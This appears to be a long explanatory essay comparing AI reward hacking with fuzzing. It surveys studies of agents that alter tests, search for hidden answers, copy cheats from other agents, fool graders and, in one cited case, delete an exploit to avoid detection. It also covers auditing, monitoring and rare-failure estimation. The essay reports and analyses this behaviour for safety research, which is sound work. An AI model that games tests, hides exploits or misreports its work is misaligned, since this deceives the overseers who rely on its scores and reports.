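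Two benchmarks measure cheating more directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. *SpecBench* (2026) counts the evaluations in which an agent's measured score improved but its real performance didn't.

| Agents and tasks | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3, HCAST | Detected cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.7% |
| Early o3, RE-Bench | Detected cheating, as a share of all runs | About 30% |
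| Agents used inside four AI companies, tasks of at least eight hours | Cheating, as a share of successful runs | At least 16% |
| Seven frontier agents, tasks with planted shortcuts | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |
| Three models, writing fast programs for graphics processors (Kernel-Bench) | Evaluations with a better score but no real gain | 73.8% |
| Three models, optimization problems (ALE-Bench) | Evaluations with a better score but no real gain | 46.8% |

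These rates cannot be compared with one another, and none measures how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. A rate based only on successful runs leaves out failed runs, whether the agent tried to cheat or worked honestly. The 57.1% figure comes from tasks with planted shortcuts, so it measures how often agents take an available shortcut, not how often ordinary tasks contain one. A score could also improve without a real gain because of overfitting to the test, with no intention to cheat. Even so, on the tasks with rates above 10%, the behaviour is far too common to be called a fluke.

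*SpecBench* reports that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps to improve their work. Fuzzing gives reason to expect this, since more steps give an agent more chances to find a loophole and build on it.

Telling agents to use valid methods had little effect. The prompts in *BAITBENCH* that stressed valid methods reduced the rate by 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognized as invalid. In one of METR's tests, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figure of 19 of 20 runs (95%) for a prompt that asked o3 to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the rise could easily be due to chance.

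The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

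### Looking for answers that aren't there

Agents also try loopholes that cannot work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each model three times on every task. The projects had already fixed these problems, so their later history contained the answers. Gui removed that history and blocked network access.

Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and rarely on easy problems. The models searched the project's recorded history first, then the raw storage where deleted versions can survive, and finally the rest of the computer.

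Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that had accidentally included the answers. If so, this strongly supports premise 3, because the search that found the loophole happened during training and the agent only has to repeat the result. The explanation is plausible, although Gui observed the finished models and not their training. The count of attempts may also be too high, because Gui's most serious category includes listing the computer's installed packages and libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons.

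### Cheats that spread between agents

An agent can use a loophole that another agent has already found. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

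The agents that worked alone all ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of them cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

A team's chance of finding a loophole therefore depends on the combined tries of all its members. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. Most of the others would then copy it. But the starting rate varied a lot between set-ups. In one experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. In another, a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

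An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejecting the cheats. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no program could pass the faulty test without cheating, so the 94% applies to a situation that strongly favoured cheating. The results also depended on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. In the networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

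A cheat also spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, though nobody had planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a gap in the grader's filter. The gap let the agent redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true while the theorem's text stayed the same. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

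People can easily overestimate how much of this cheating comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

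### Mild loopholes and extreme ones

Most of these loopholes are far less serious than the disasters in Yudkowsky's stories. The agents altered tests, copied answers or tricked a grader. METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)", because it was usually easy to notice and the agents often described what they were doing.

This may be partly because agents have little to gain from drastic action on these tests. A nine-line file already gets full marks on SWE-bench Verified, so an agent has no reason to look for a more extreme plan. Obvious cheats are also the ones people are most likely to count. METR warned that penalizing the cheating a monitor can see might teach models to cheat more subtly. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But Wang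 and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after running it, to avoid detection.

A loophole's harm also depends on where someone uses the result. Feldt's braking software did no damage in a simulator, but on a real aircraft carrier it could have killed the pilot. The case also fits the edge instantiation hypothesis fairly well, because the best-scoring solution used an extreme force that nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an even closer match. An evolutionary search for a better optical system beat, by a factor of two, two designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, because nobody had set a limit on thickness.

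In both the lens and landing examples, the search could reach the extreme by pushing a few numbers further in one direction. Flooding a workplace with self-built machines would take a long series of correct real-world steps, many of which would bring no reward on their own. These examples are not evidence that a search using little compute could find such a plan.

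## Where an AI agent's search differs from a fuzzer's

The comparison with fuzzing could fail even if AI objectives contain loopholes and training finds some of them. A fuzzer makes crude inputs for a program that restarts immediately, and the tester uses a fixed check to detect when an input breaks something. An AI agent gets its options from a trained model, may act in a world that doesn't restart, and picks whichever option scores best. These differences matter for the whole analogy, especially for premise 4, that an agent takes a loophole when it finds one.

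### Searching for failures and searching for a high score

A tester keeps any input that makes the program fail, because the tester is looking for failures. An agent that compares options by score passes over a low-scoring loophole as it would any other low-scoring option, so how well the loopholes score matters more than how many the agent finds.

Suppose one option in 10,000 is a loophole, and an agent draws n options at random and takes the highest-scoring one. The table shows the chance that it takes a loophole, under three assumptions about how loopholes score.

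| Options compared (n) | Loopholes outscore everything else | Loopholes score like ordinary options | Loopholes outscore 99% of ordinary options but lose to the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.01% | Almost zero |

If loopholes outscore every other option, the agent takes one whenever it draws one, so its chance of taking a loophole is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as it is for a fuzzer. If loopholes score like ordinary options, each of the n options is equally likely to score highest, so the chance stays at 0.01% however many the agent compares. If loopholes score well but not best, the chance rises with a little more search and then falls with a lot more, because a large search nearly always finds a legitimate option that scores higher.

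Picking the best of many options can make a very unlikely result almost certain. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number has about a 0.003% chance of being above 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) But the largest of a million such numbers is almost always above 4.

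He also shows that a strong search can turn a tiny change in the goal into a very different result. If a search draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one farthest from 0.499, its pick is near 0 about as often as it is near 1. With 1,000 numbers the pick is near 1 about 93% of the time, and with a million it almost always is, because 1 is slightly farther from 0.499 than 0 is. If the goal is instead the number farthest from 0.501, the million-number search almost always picks one near 0, but someone who watched only the ten-number search could hardly tell the two goals apart.

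Both examples assume that the search selects for the rare thing. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common set-up where this may or may not be true. A language model writes N answers, a safety filter removes those it classes as unsafe, and a reward model scores the rest and picks the best. The loophole is an unsafe answer that gets past the filter.

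In their simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly removed the rest. The unsafe answers were worth less, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. The result was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one answer to choose from and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When they instead chose at random among the answers that passed, the rate stayed near 2.3%.

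The effect was much weaker with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful ones. The unsafe rate was 9.1% for a single answer. Choosing the best of 256 raised it to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another. The answers and the filter were the same both times, so the difference came from how the two models ranked the answers. More search therefore doesn't always make loopholes more likely, even if some are present.

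Even so, taking the top score favours overrated options, because the agent may choose a loophole that the scorer overrates but will drop one that the scorer underrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that an error matters only if it changes the ranking. A scorer that gives every answer ten points too many still picks the right one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which real quality eventually fell as a model chose among more answers, and the problem was more pronounced when some of the reward model's training data had wrong labels.

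Search is also more likely to select a loophole on hard tasks, because honest attempts score badly. The nine-line file that passes every test in SWE-bench Verified scores the same as a correct solution, but higher than any honest attempt that fails.

### Options that a person might think of

A blind fuzzer's inputs look nothing like the files people normally give a program. A language model is trained on human writing, so it mostly proposes actions a person might take. Loopholes could therefore be far rarer among its proposals than among random actions.

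In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) counted how often a small language model produced 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer that can fool AI judges, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before any training against a judge, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers to maths problems were of these kinds, or about one in 9,200. Wahi points out that an agent that picks the best of n answers can only return one that the model proposed. At one in 9,200, the best of 100 would be one of these answers at most about 1% of the time, however highly the judge scored them.

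This rarity also protected the model in training. Lyu and colleagues trained the unmodified model for 300 rounds of 256 answers against a judge that was easy to fool. It produced only five empty answers in 76,800 and didn't learn to use any loophole. In their main experiments, models that did learn to use a loophole had first received between 234 and 804 rewards for using it. At a rate of one in 9,200, the model would produce an empty answer about every 36 rounds, so receiving 234 rewards would take about 8,400 rounds, even if the judge accepted every one. The real figure would be lower, because each reward makes the behaviour slightly more common. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the bounded-search objection, since the loopholes existed and the judge would have rewarded them, but the model didn't learn to use them in a training run of ordinary size.

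Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce rare loopholes more often, to see which ones it would then exploit. Before training, they measured how often the model gave each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it, and they multiplied the two rates. A loophole took hold in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest product. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs, so using a fuzzer-like audit to rank loopholes by how often they fool the judge would have identified the wrong one in the other six.

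In one pair of runs, the judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, but the model gave "{" several times as often and exploited it first. In three of the four runs where loopholes competed this way, the one the judge accepted more often had taken over by the end. The model's habits determined which loophole it exploited first, but the score had more influence on which one it ended up using.

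The runs also show why difficulty matters. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, an accepted one gets credit of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Loopholes took hold only on the hard problems, where an accepted loophole is often the only success in its group. An answer that is the only one accepted gets credit of about 2.5, while each of six accepted answers gets about 0.5.

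Training can also make a model propose loopholes more often than chance would. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models. The difference is consistent with training teaching agents to look for loopholes, but one pair of models can't show how large the effect usually is.

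A model that understands how graders work may look for their weak points directly. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long software engineering tasks, describes a model called Sol that tried to recover hidden test data by searching through possible values of the random seeds used to generate it. This is close to blind fuzzing, but Sol chose the method because it understood what a seed was for. The search failed, as did every attempt by the 14 models tested to tamper with the grader, which kept its own clean copy of the code.

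### What each attempt costs

Fuzzing works partly because a failed attempt has no consequences. The program restarts, and the next input runs on a fresh copy. An agent that sends an email or deletes a database can't start over this way, so it can't try 10,000 versions of the action to see which scores best.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 AI agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. About 62% were in the mildest class, tools that only read information. The least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders, contained 21.5% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that do more than read.

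These figures are rough because the labels are drafts written with AI assistance and the classification counts each tool by its broadest effect. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with 75. He moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one, so the share of irreversible tools may be higher than in the draft.

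Undoing an action can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that few systems can undo outside effects such as payments and deletions. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware describes an agent that reportedly erased months of work on a production server.

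An agent can make only a limited number of attempts during use, but it can do most of its searching beforehand, in training. A training run can repeat a task thousands of times in a simulator, and the finished agent then needs only one real attempt. Some systems also make it easy for the agent to retry while it works. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state but lets it keep a note about what went wrong. This resembles a fuzzer restarting a program and keeping the useful input, but it works only where the agent's surroundings can be reset.

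An agent can also imagine an action's results and compare many plans before acting. These imagined attempts take little compute, but they are less informative than real ones. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents in a simulated household and suggests that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes comes from restating what the agent already knows. It warns that an agent may trust an optimistic simulation and take an action that can't work.

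When an agent searches by imagining the results of its plans, it can find plans that appear to succeed only because its model of the world is wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined robot control systems that generate N candidate actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. As N grew, the systems increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too high. Low-compute internal search therefore finds edge cases, but some of them are prediction errors that bring the agent no reward in reality.

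The number of attempts also depends on how many copies of an agent are running. Suppose each of 1,000 copies takes 20 irreversible actions a day, and each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being a harmful mistake. Together, the copies will make an average of two harmful mistakes a day, with an 86% chance of at least one on any given day. Even if each attempt is expensive, that doesn't protect people when the copies' attempts add up and nobody can undo the harmful ones.

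### Whether an agent can learn to reject loopholes

A fuzzer's oracle applies the same rule to every run. Training partly shapes how an agent judges plans, so the agent may have learned to recognise loopholes and reject them. Many people do this, as when an accountant notices an illegal way to cut a client's tax bill and never considers using it.

The simplest way to model this is as a lower failure rate. If loopholes make up one option in 10,000 and outscore everything else, an agent that rejects 99% of them behaves as if they made up one in a million. With 10,000 options to compare, its chance of taking one falls from 63% to 1%. With a million, it goes back up to 63%. Rejecting 99% of loopholes therefore lets an agent search a hundred times as many options at the same risk, but the risk still grows with the amount of search. The calculation may also understate the risk, because the loopholes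 that remain are the ones the agent finds hardest to recognise.

Some alignment researchers think this treats an agent's values too much like a filter. They compare a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with one who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he finds ways to fool her. The second has no interest in a plan that only looks like work. On this view, an agent that really wants diamonds would avoid lines of thought that might lead it to accept fakes, because it would end up with fewer diamonds.

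The main reply is that the second child has to learn its values, and it may learn the wrong ones. If trainers reward an agent for what they think are diamonds and some are only pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value the pictures. It would then pursue them with no wish to fool anyone and no reason to reject them. The two sides seem to be discussing different risks. An agent with roughly the right values may well avoid exploiting small flaws in them, but this doesn't help if training gave it the wrong values.

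Some current agents reject loopholes, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, but the agents in *BAITBENCH* often used loopholes they had recognised. This suggests that a model can learn to reject loopholes, but that recognising a loophole is not enough to make the model reject it.

Designers can also have an agent choose at random among several high-scoring options, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In the robot study, a moderate amount of this randomness improved results when the controller had 75 candidates, though no single setting worked best for everything. Wachi and colleagues used a related method and proved an upper limit on the unsafe rate that doesn't grow with N. Neither method can remove a loophole that is already among the options. With the reward model that ranked answers well, the method from Wachi and colleagues did slightly worse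 than taking the top answer, at 8.7% unsafe against 6.8%.

Blocking individual loopholes seems to be less effective. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer, and each time a different kind became common.

### One odd input or a long plan

A single odd input can crash a program, but a disaster like the flooded workplace takes many steps, and an agent has to get nearly all of them right.

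A search without understanding is unlikely to find a long plan that works. If a plan has 20 steps and a random choice is right one time in ten at each step, the search needs about 10²⁰ attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take about three billion years. Coverage feedback would help only if the early steps gave some sign of progress, which they often would not.

A long sequence of required steps is much weaker protection against a capable agent than against a fuzzer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it completes them 82% of the time. Developers are also deliberately improving this ability because people want agents to complete long tasks. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours even with cheating counted as failure.

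An agent that can carry out a long plan won't necessarily choose it, because an extra step usually adds another chance of failure, which lowers the plan's expected score. If an honest plan succeeds 90% of the time, a loophole that succeeds 36% of the time has to score at least 2.5 times as much when it works to be worth choosing. That is possible when the objective has no upper limit, like the number of smiling faces, but not on a test with a maximum mark, which may be one reason why the loopholes that agents use on benchmarks are so short.

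*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out another way depth can make things worse. An irreversible early action limits later corrections, and uncertainty about the right action carries forward from step to step. An agent could therefore get into serious trouble through a series of ordinary mistakes, without ever choosing an extreme plan.

A long task also gives an agent more opportunities to find a short loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games with planted loopholes. The models often needed several games, with some wins and losses, before they discovered a loophole, and then they almost always used it again. But long tasks don't always lead to much cheating. In *OWE-Bench*, attempts to exploit the test appeared in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), and just eight of them earned anything.

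These studies concern short loopholes inside long tasks. They don't measure how often an agent would find and carry out a long harmful plan, and the research on repeated sampling doesn't show this either. Wachi and colleagues say their results don't cover planning agents, whose later options depend on how earlier ones scored. They think such agents might amplify errors more strongly, but did not test this. The evidence on depth is too limited to support either side with much confidence.

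### Whether a search needs an adversary

Several of these differences reflect an older dispute about whether AI safety resembles computer security. Security professionals expect someone to look for any flaw in a system, so they try to rely on as few assumptions as possible, a habit often called the security mindset.

Yudkowsky argues for applying the security mindset to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that reads one kilobyte of input, so it has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. The philanthropist concludes that the problem is the attacker's intelligence. The professional answers that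 the "adversary" part matters less than the "optimization" part, because any process that selects for particular outcomes can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

The example supports only part of the argument from fuzzing. Its failure rate is about 10⁻²³⁰⁰, far below that of any fault a blind fuzzer has found. It shows that an informed search can succeed where a random one has almost no chance, much as a model that read the code found the OpenBSD fault, but it gives no reason to think that a search using little compute would succeed.

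Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to comparing AI alignment with computer security. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers study it. Pope argues that training has no such attacker, so if a method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process won't change to defeat it. He accepts that every AI, like every human, will behave badly on some inputs, but he thinks what matters is whether the AI steers towards those inputs or away from them. For example, ChatGPT does not look for inputs that would make it break its rules, though its users do.

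Pope's critics reply that training doesn't need an adversary or intentions to produce a program with the wrong goals. Training searches for a program that scores well, and if one with the wrong goals scores best, training will tend to produce it. Pope agrees that an AI with bad goals could become an adversary after training. He and his critics disagree mostly about how often training would produce such an AI.

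The evidence supports the critics on one narrow point, that selection alone can find loopholes. The evolution strategy that discovered the Q\*bert bug had no understanding of the game and no intention of breaking it. Wahi describes a similar case in which an automatic process revised the prompt for an AI that looked for defects. One revision raised that AI's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the defect reports were no more precise than before.

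That evidence concerns the process that produces an agent, not the choices a finished agent makes, so it doesn't refute Pope's point about steering. His 99% refers to whole AIs, whereas the selection example is about options within a single search. If one AI in a hundred turns out badly, nothing amplifies that 1% unless developers train many AIs and keep the one with the best score. Developers do compare versions and keep the better ones, so some amplification is likely, but the number of versions they compare is far smaller than the number of inputs a fuzzer tries.

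It is still unclear whether fully trained agents avoid loopholes, and the answer seems to differ between models. Pope reports that GPT-4, in a scenario he had adjusted, switched off a set of cameras about half the time to avoid an input meant to manipulate it. This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from an informal test of an old model. In more recent experiments on cheating, some agents reported loopholes and others sought them out.

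Both sides would accept an objective that has no loopholes. Garrabrant's post begins with a puzzle about numbers written using only the digits 0 and 1. The number 82,000 can be written this way in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has found a number above 1 that can also be written this way in base 6, although people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits long. A commenter pointed out that if there is no such number, even a superintelligent AI won't find one. Yudkowsky's security professional concedes the same about a program with no way to misbehave. The verified parts of CompCert come close to being such a program, but nobody knows how to write an objective that captures what people want from an AI with so few loopholes.

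*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that AI developers must become security experts because they are building powerful optimizers. A commenter suggests a more practical compromise, that developers try not to create an adversary. Their systems would then need very low failure rates but would not have to withstand a determined attack. In the selection example, where an agent compares a million options and loopholes outscore every honest one, keeping the risk of choosing a loophole to 1% requires that at most about one option in 100 million be a loophole.

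## Random testing as a way to find rare failures in AI agents

The record of fuzzing also gives developers some hope. If a search that uses little compute can find edge cases, developers can run one on their own AI before release and fix what it finds. The AI is the system under test, and a failure is any output or action that developers would not accept. What developers can conclude is less clear if the tests find nothing.

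### What a clean result is worth

An agent that fails each test with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 for large n. So if an agent passes all n tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the limit at 3 in 10,000. If people use the agent a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but developers can't tell from these tests. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need three million clean tests. A fuzzer can run that many in under an hour, but an agent that takes ten minutes per task would need 57 years, or three weeks with 1,000 copies running at once.

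The rule holds only if the tests are independent draws from the same mix of tasks as real use, and the tester notices every failure. If the 10,000 tests are variations on 100 scenarios, and the agent reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, they give only about as much evidence as 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

### Random and guided tests of trained agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how many random tests it takes to find a failure. They trained two kinds of agent in simulation. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. For each try, the tester could choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose.

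Random search drew starting conditions at random. Guided search drew many starting conditions and used a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from each. It then ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent failed.

The predictor was hard to train because a typical finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 tries, too rarely to learn from. Each try also showed only whether the agent fell, not how close it came, so a search on that agent alone couldn't tell whether it was getting closer to a failure. A fuzzer that has to match four bytes in a single test has the same problem. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed much more often.

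They also replayed the starts that had caused failures during training. The table gives the median number of tries needed to find a failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Guided by the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

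The typical humanoid agent had a 91% chance of never falling in 10,000 random tests. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would have required about 330,000 tests, more than the agent went through in all of its training. Random search took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Replaying old failures was less reliable because an agent can learn to handle specific cases from training and still fail on others, much as a patch can block only the known exploit. For one humanoid agent, none of the old failure cases still made it fail, so the search had to go back to random starts.

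Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so it could not distinguish among them. The guided method picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

This depends on the weaker agents failing in much the same way as the finished one. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct the search elsewhere. Both tasks were simple enough for a simulator to recognise a failure automatically.

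### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a tester can't expect to see one. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, Hilton (2025) describes the problem of estimating their probability anyway. For example, a developer who can do a billion runs might want to know about a catastrophe with a probability below one in a billion.

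Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by drawing inputs from a mix where failures are common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million, and the tester finds a mix that makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely. About one draw in ten then fails, or 100 out of 1,000. The tester counts each as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 100 / (1,000 × 100,000), or one in a million. Uesato and colleagues used this correction to estimate how often their agents failed. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 tries instead of 510,000.

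Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) with only one, two or four layers. In place of a catastrophe, each method estimated how likely the model was to choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model.

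Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Another used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before it outputs a token. It split the activations from each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

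Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simple bell-curve fit did barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton point out that their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and that the failure was a single token, which a developer could easily filter out. The failures people worry about are more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions.

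The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Importance sampling has to find at least one failing input, and for the rarest tokens it often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a measure that can handle zeros. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method, a step-by-step search through the activations, did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better than theirs because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, an estimate that is too high may well be better than one that is too low.

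It may even be possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the inputs as a whole and calculate how each layer changes that description. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, their method had an error of under 30% for probabilities near two in a million, which are about 100 times too small for that many samples to measure. But these were simple networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure that the calculation doesn't track, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method must handle trained networks to have any practical use.

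Importance sampling already works on the outputs of larger language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the least affected model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

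Some of these may be false alarms, because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests the judge was more accurate than that, but even a very small error rate matters with so many samples.

Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected their estimates for the change. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

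### AI systems that search for misbehaviour

Developers now also use AI models as testers. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several of these automated auditors, including Petri. In Petri, one model invents a scenario, simulates the tested model's tools, and talks to that model over many turns. Anthropic used auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. Some auditors can return a conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer goes back to a saved input.

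It is hard to know what an auditor has missed unless someone has planted the misbehaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and many trained not to confess to it. The investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Behaviours learned from made-up documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and further training against detection made the models harder still to audit. Nobody knows which of these cases is most like misbehaviour that develops by accident.

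According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditors often refuse or fail to get the harmful result when a test requires them to act as a malicious user, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. This claim supports the case for the rival tool that *ANCHOR* presents, but the problem is plausible for auditors built on models with safety training.

An auditor's results also don't directly measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If an auditor gets a model to misbehave in 50 of 1,000 conversations, the model doesn't necessarily misbehave in 5% of ordinary ones, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. Importance sampling could correct for this only if the tester knew how much more common the auditor's scenarios were in the test than in real use.

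### Real use that differs from the tests

People may use an agent in ways that the tests rarely covered. Suppose an agent fails half the time on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 tests but one in 1,000 real uses. Ten thousand tests would then have a 95% chance of finding no failures. At a million uses a day, the agent would fail about 500 times a day, well above the upper limit of 300 estimated with the rule of three.

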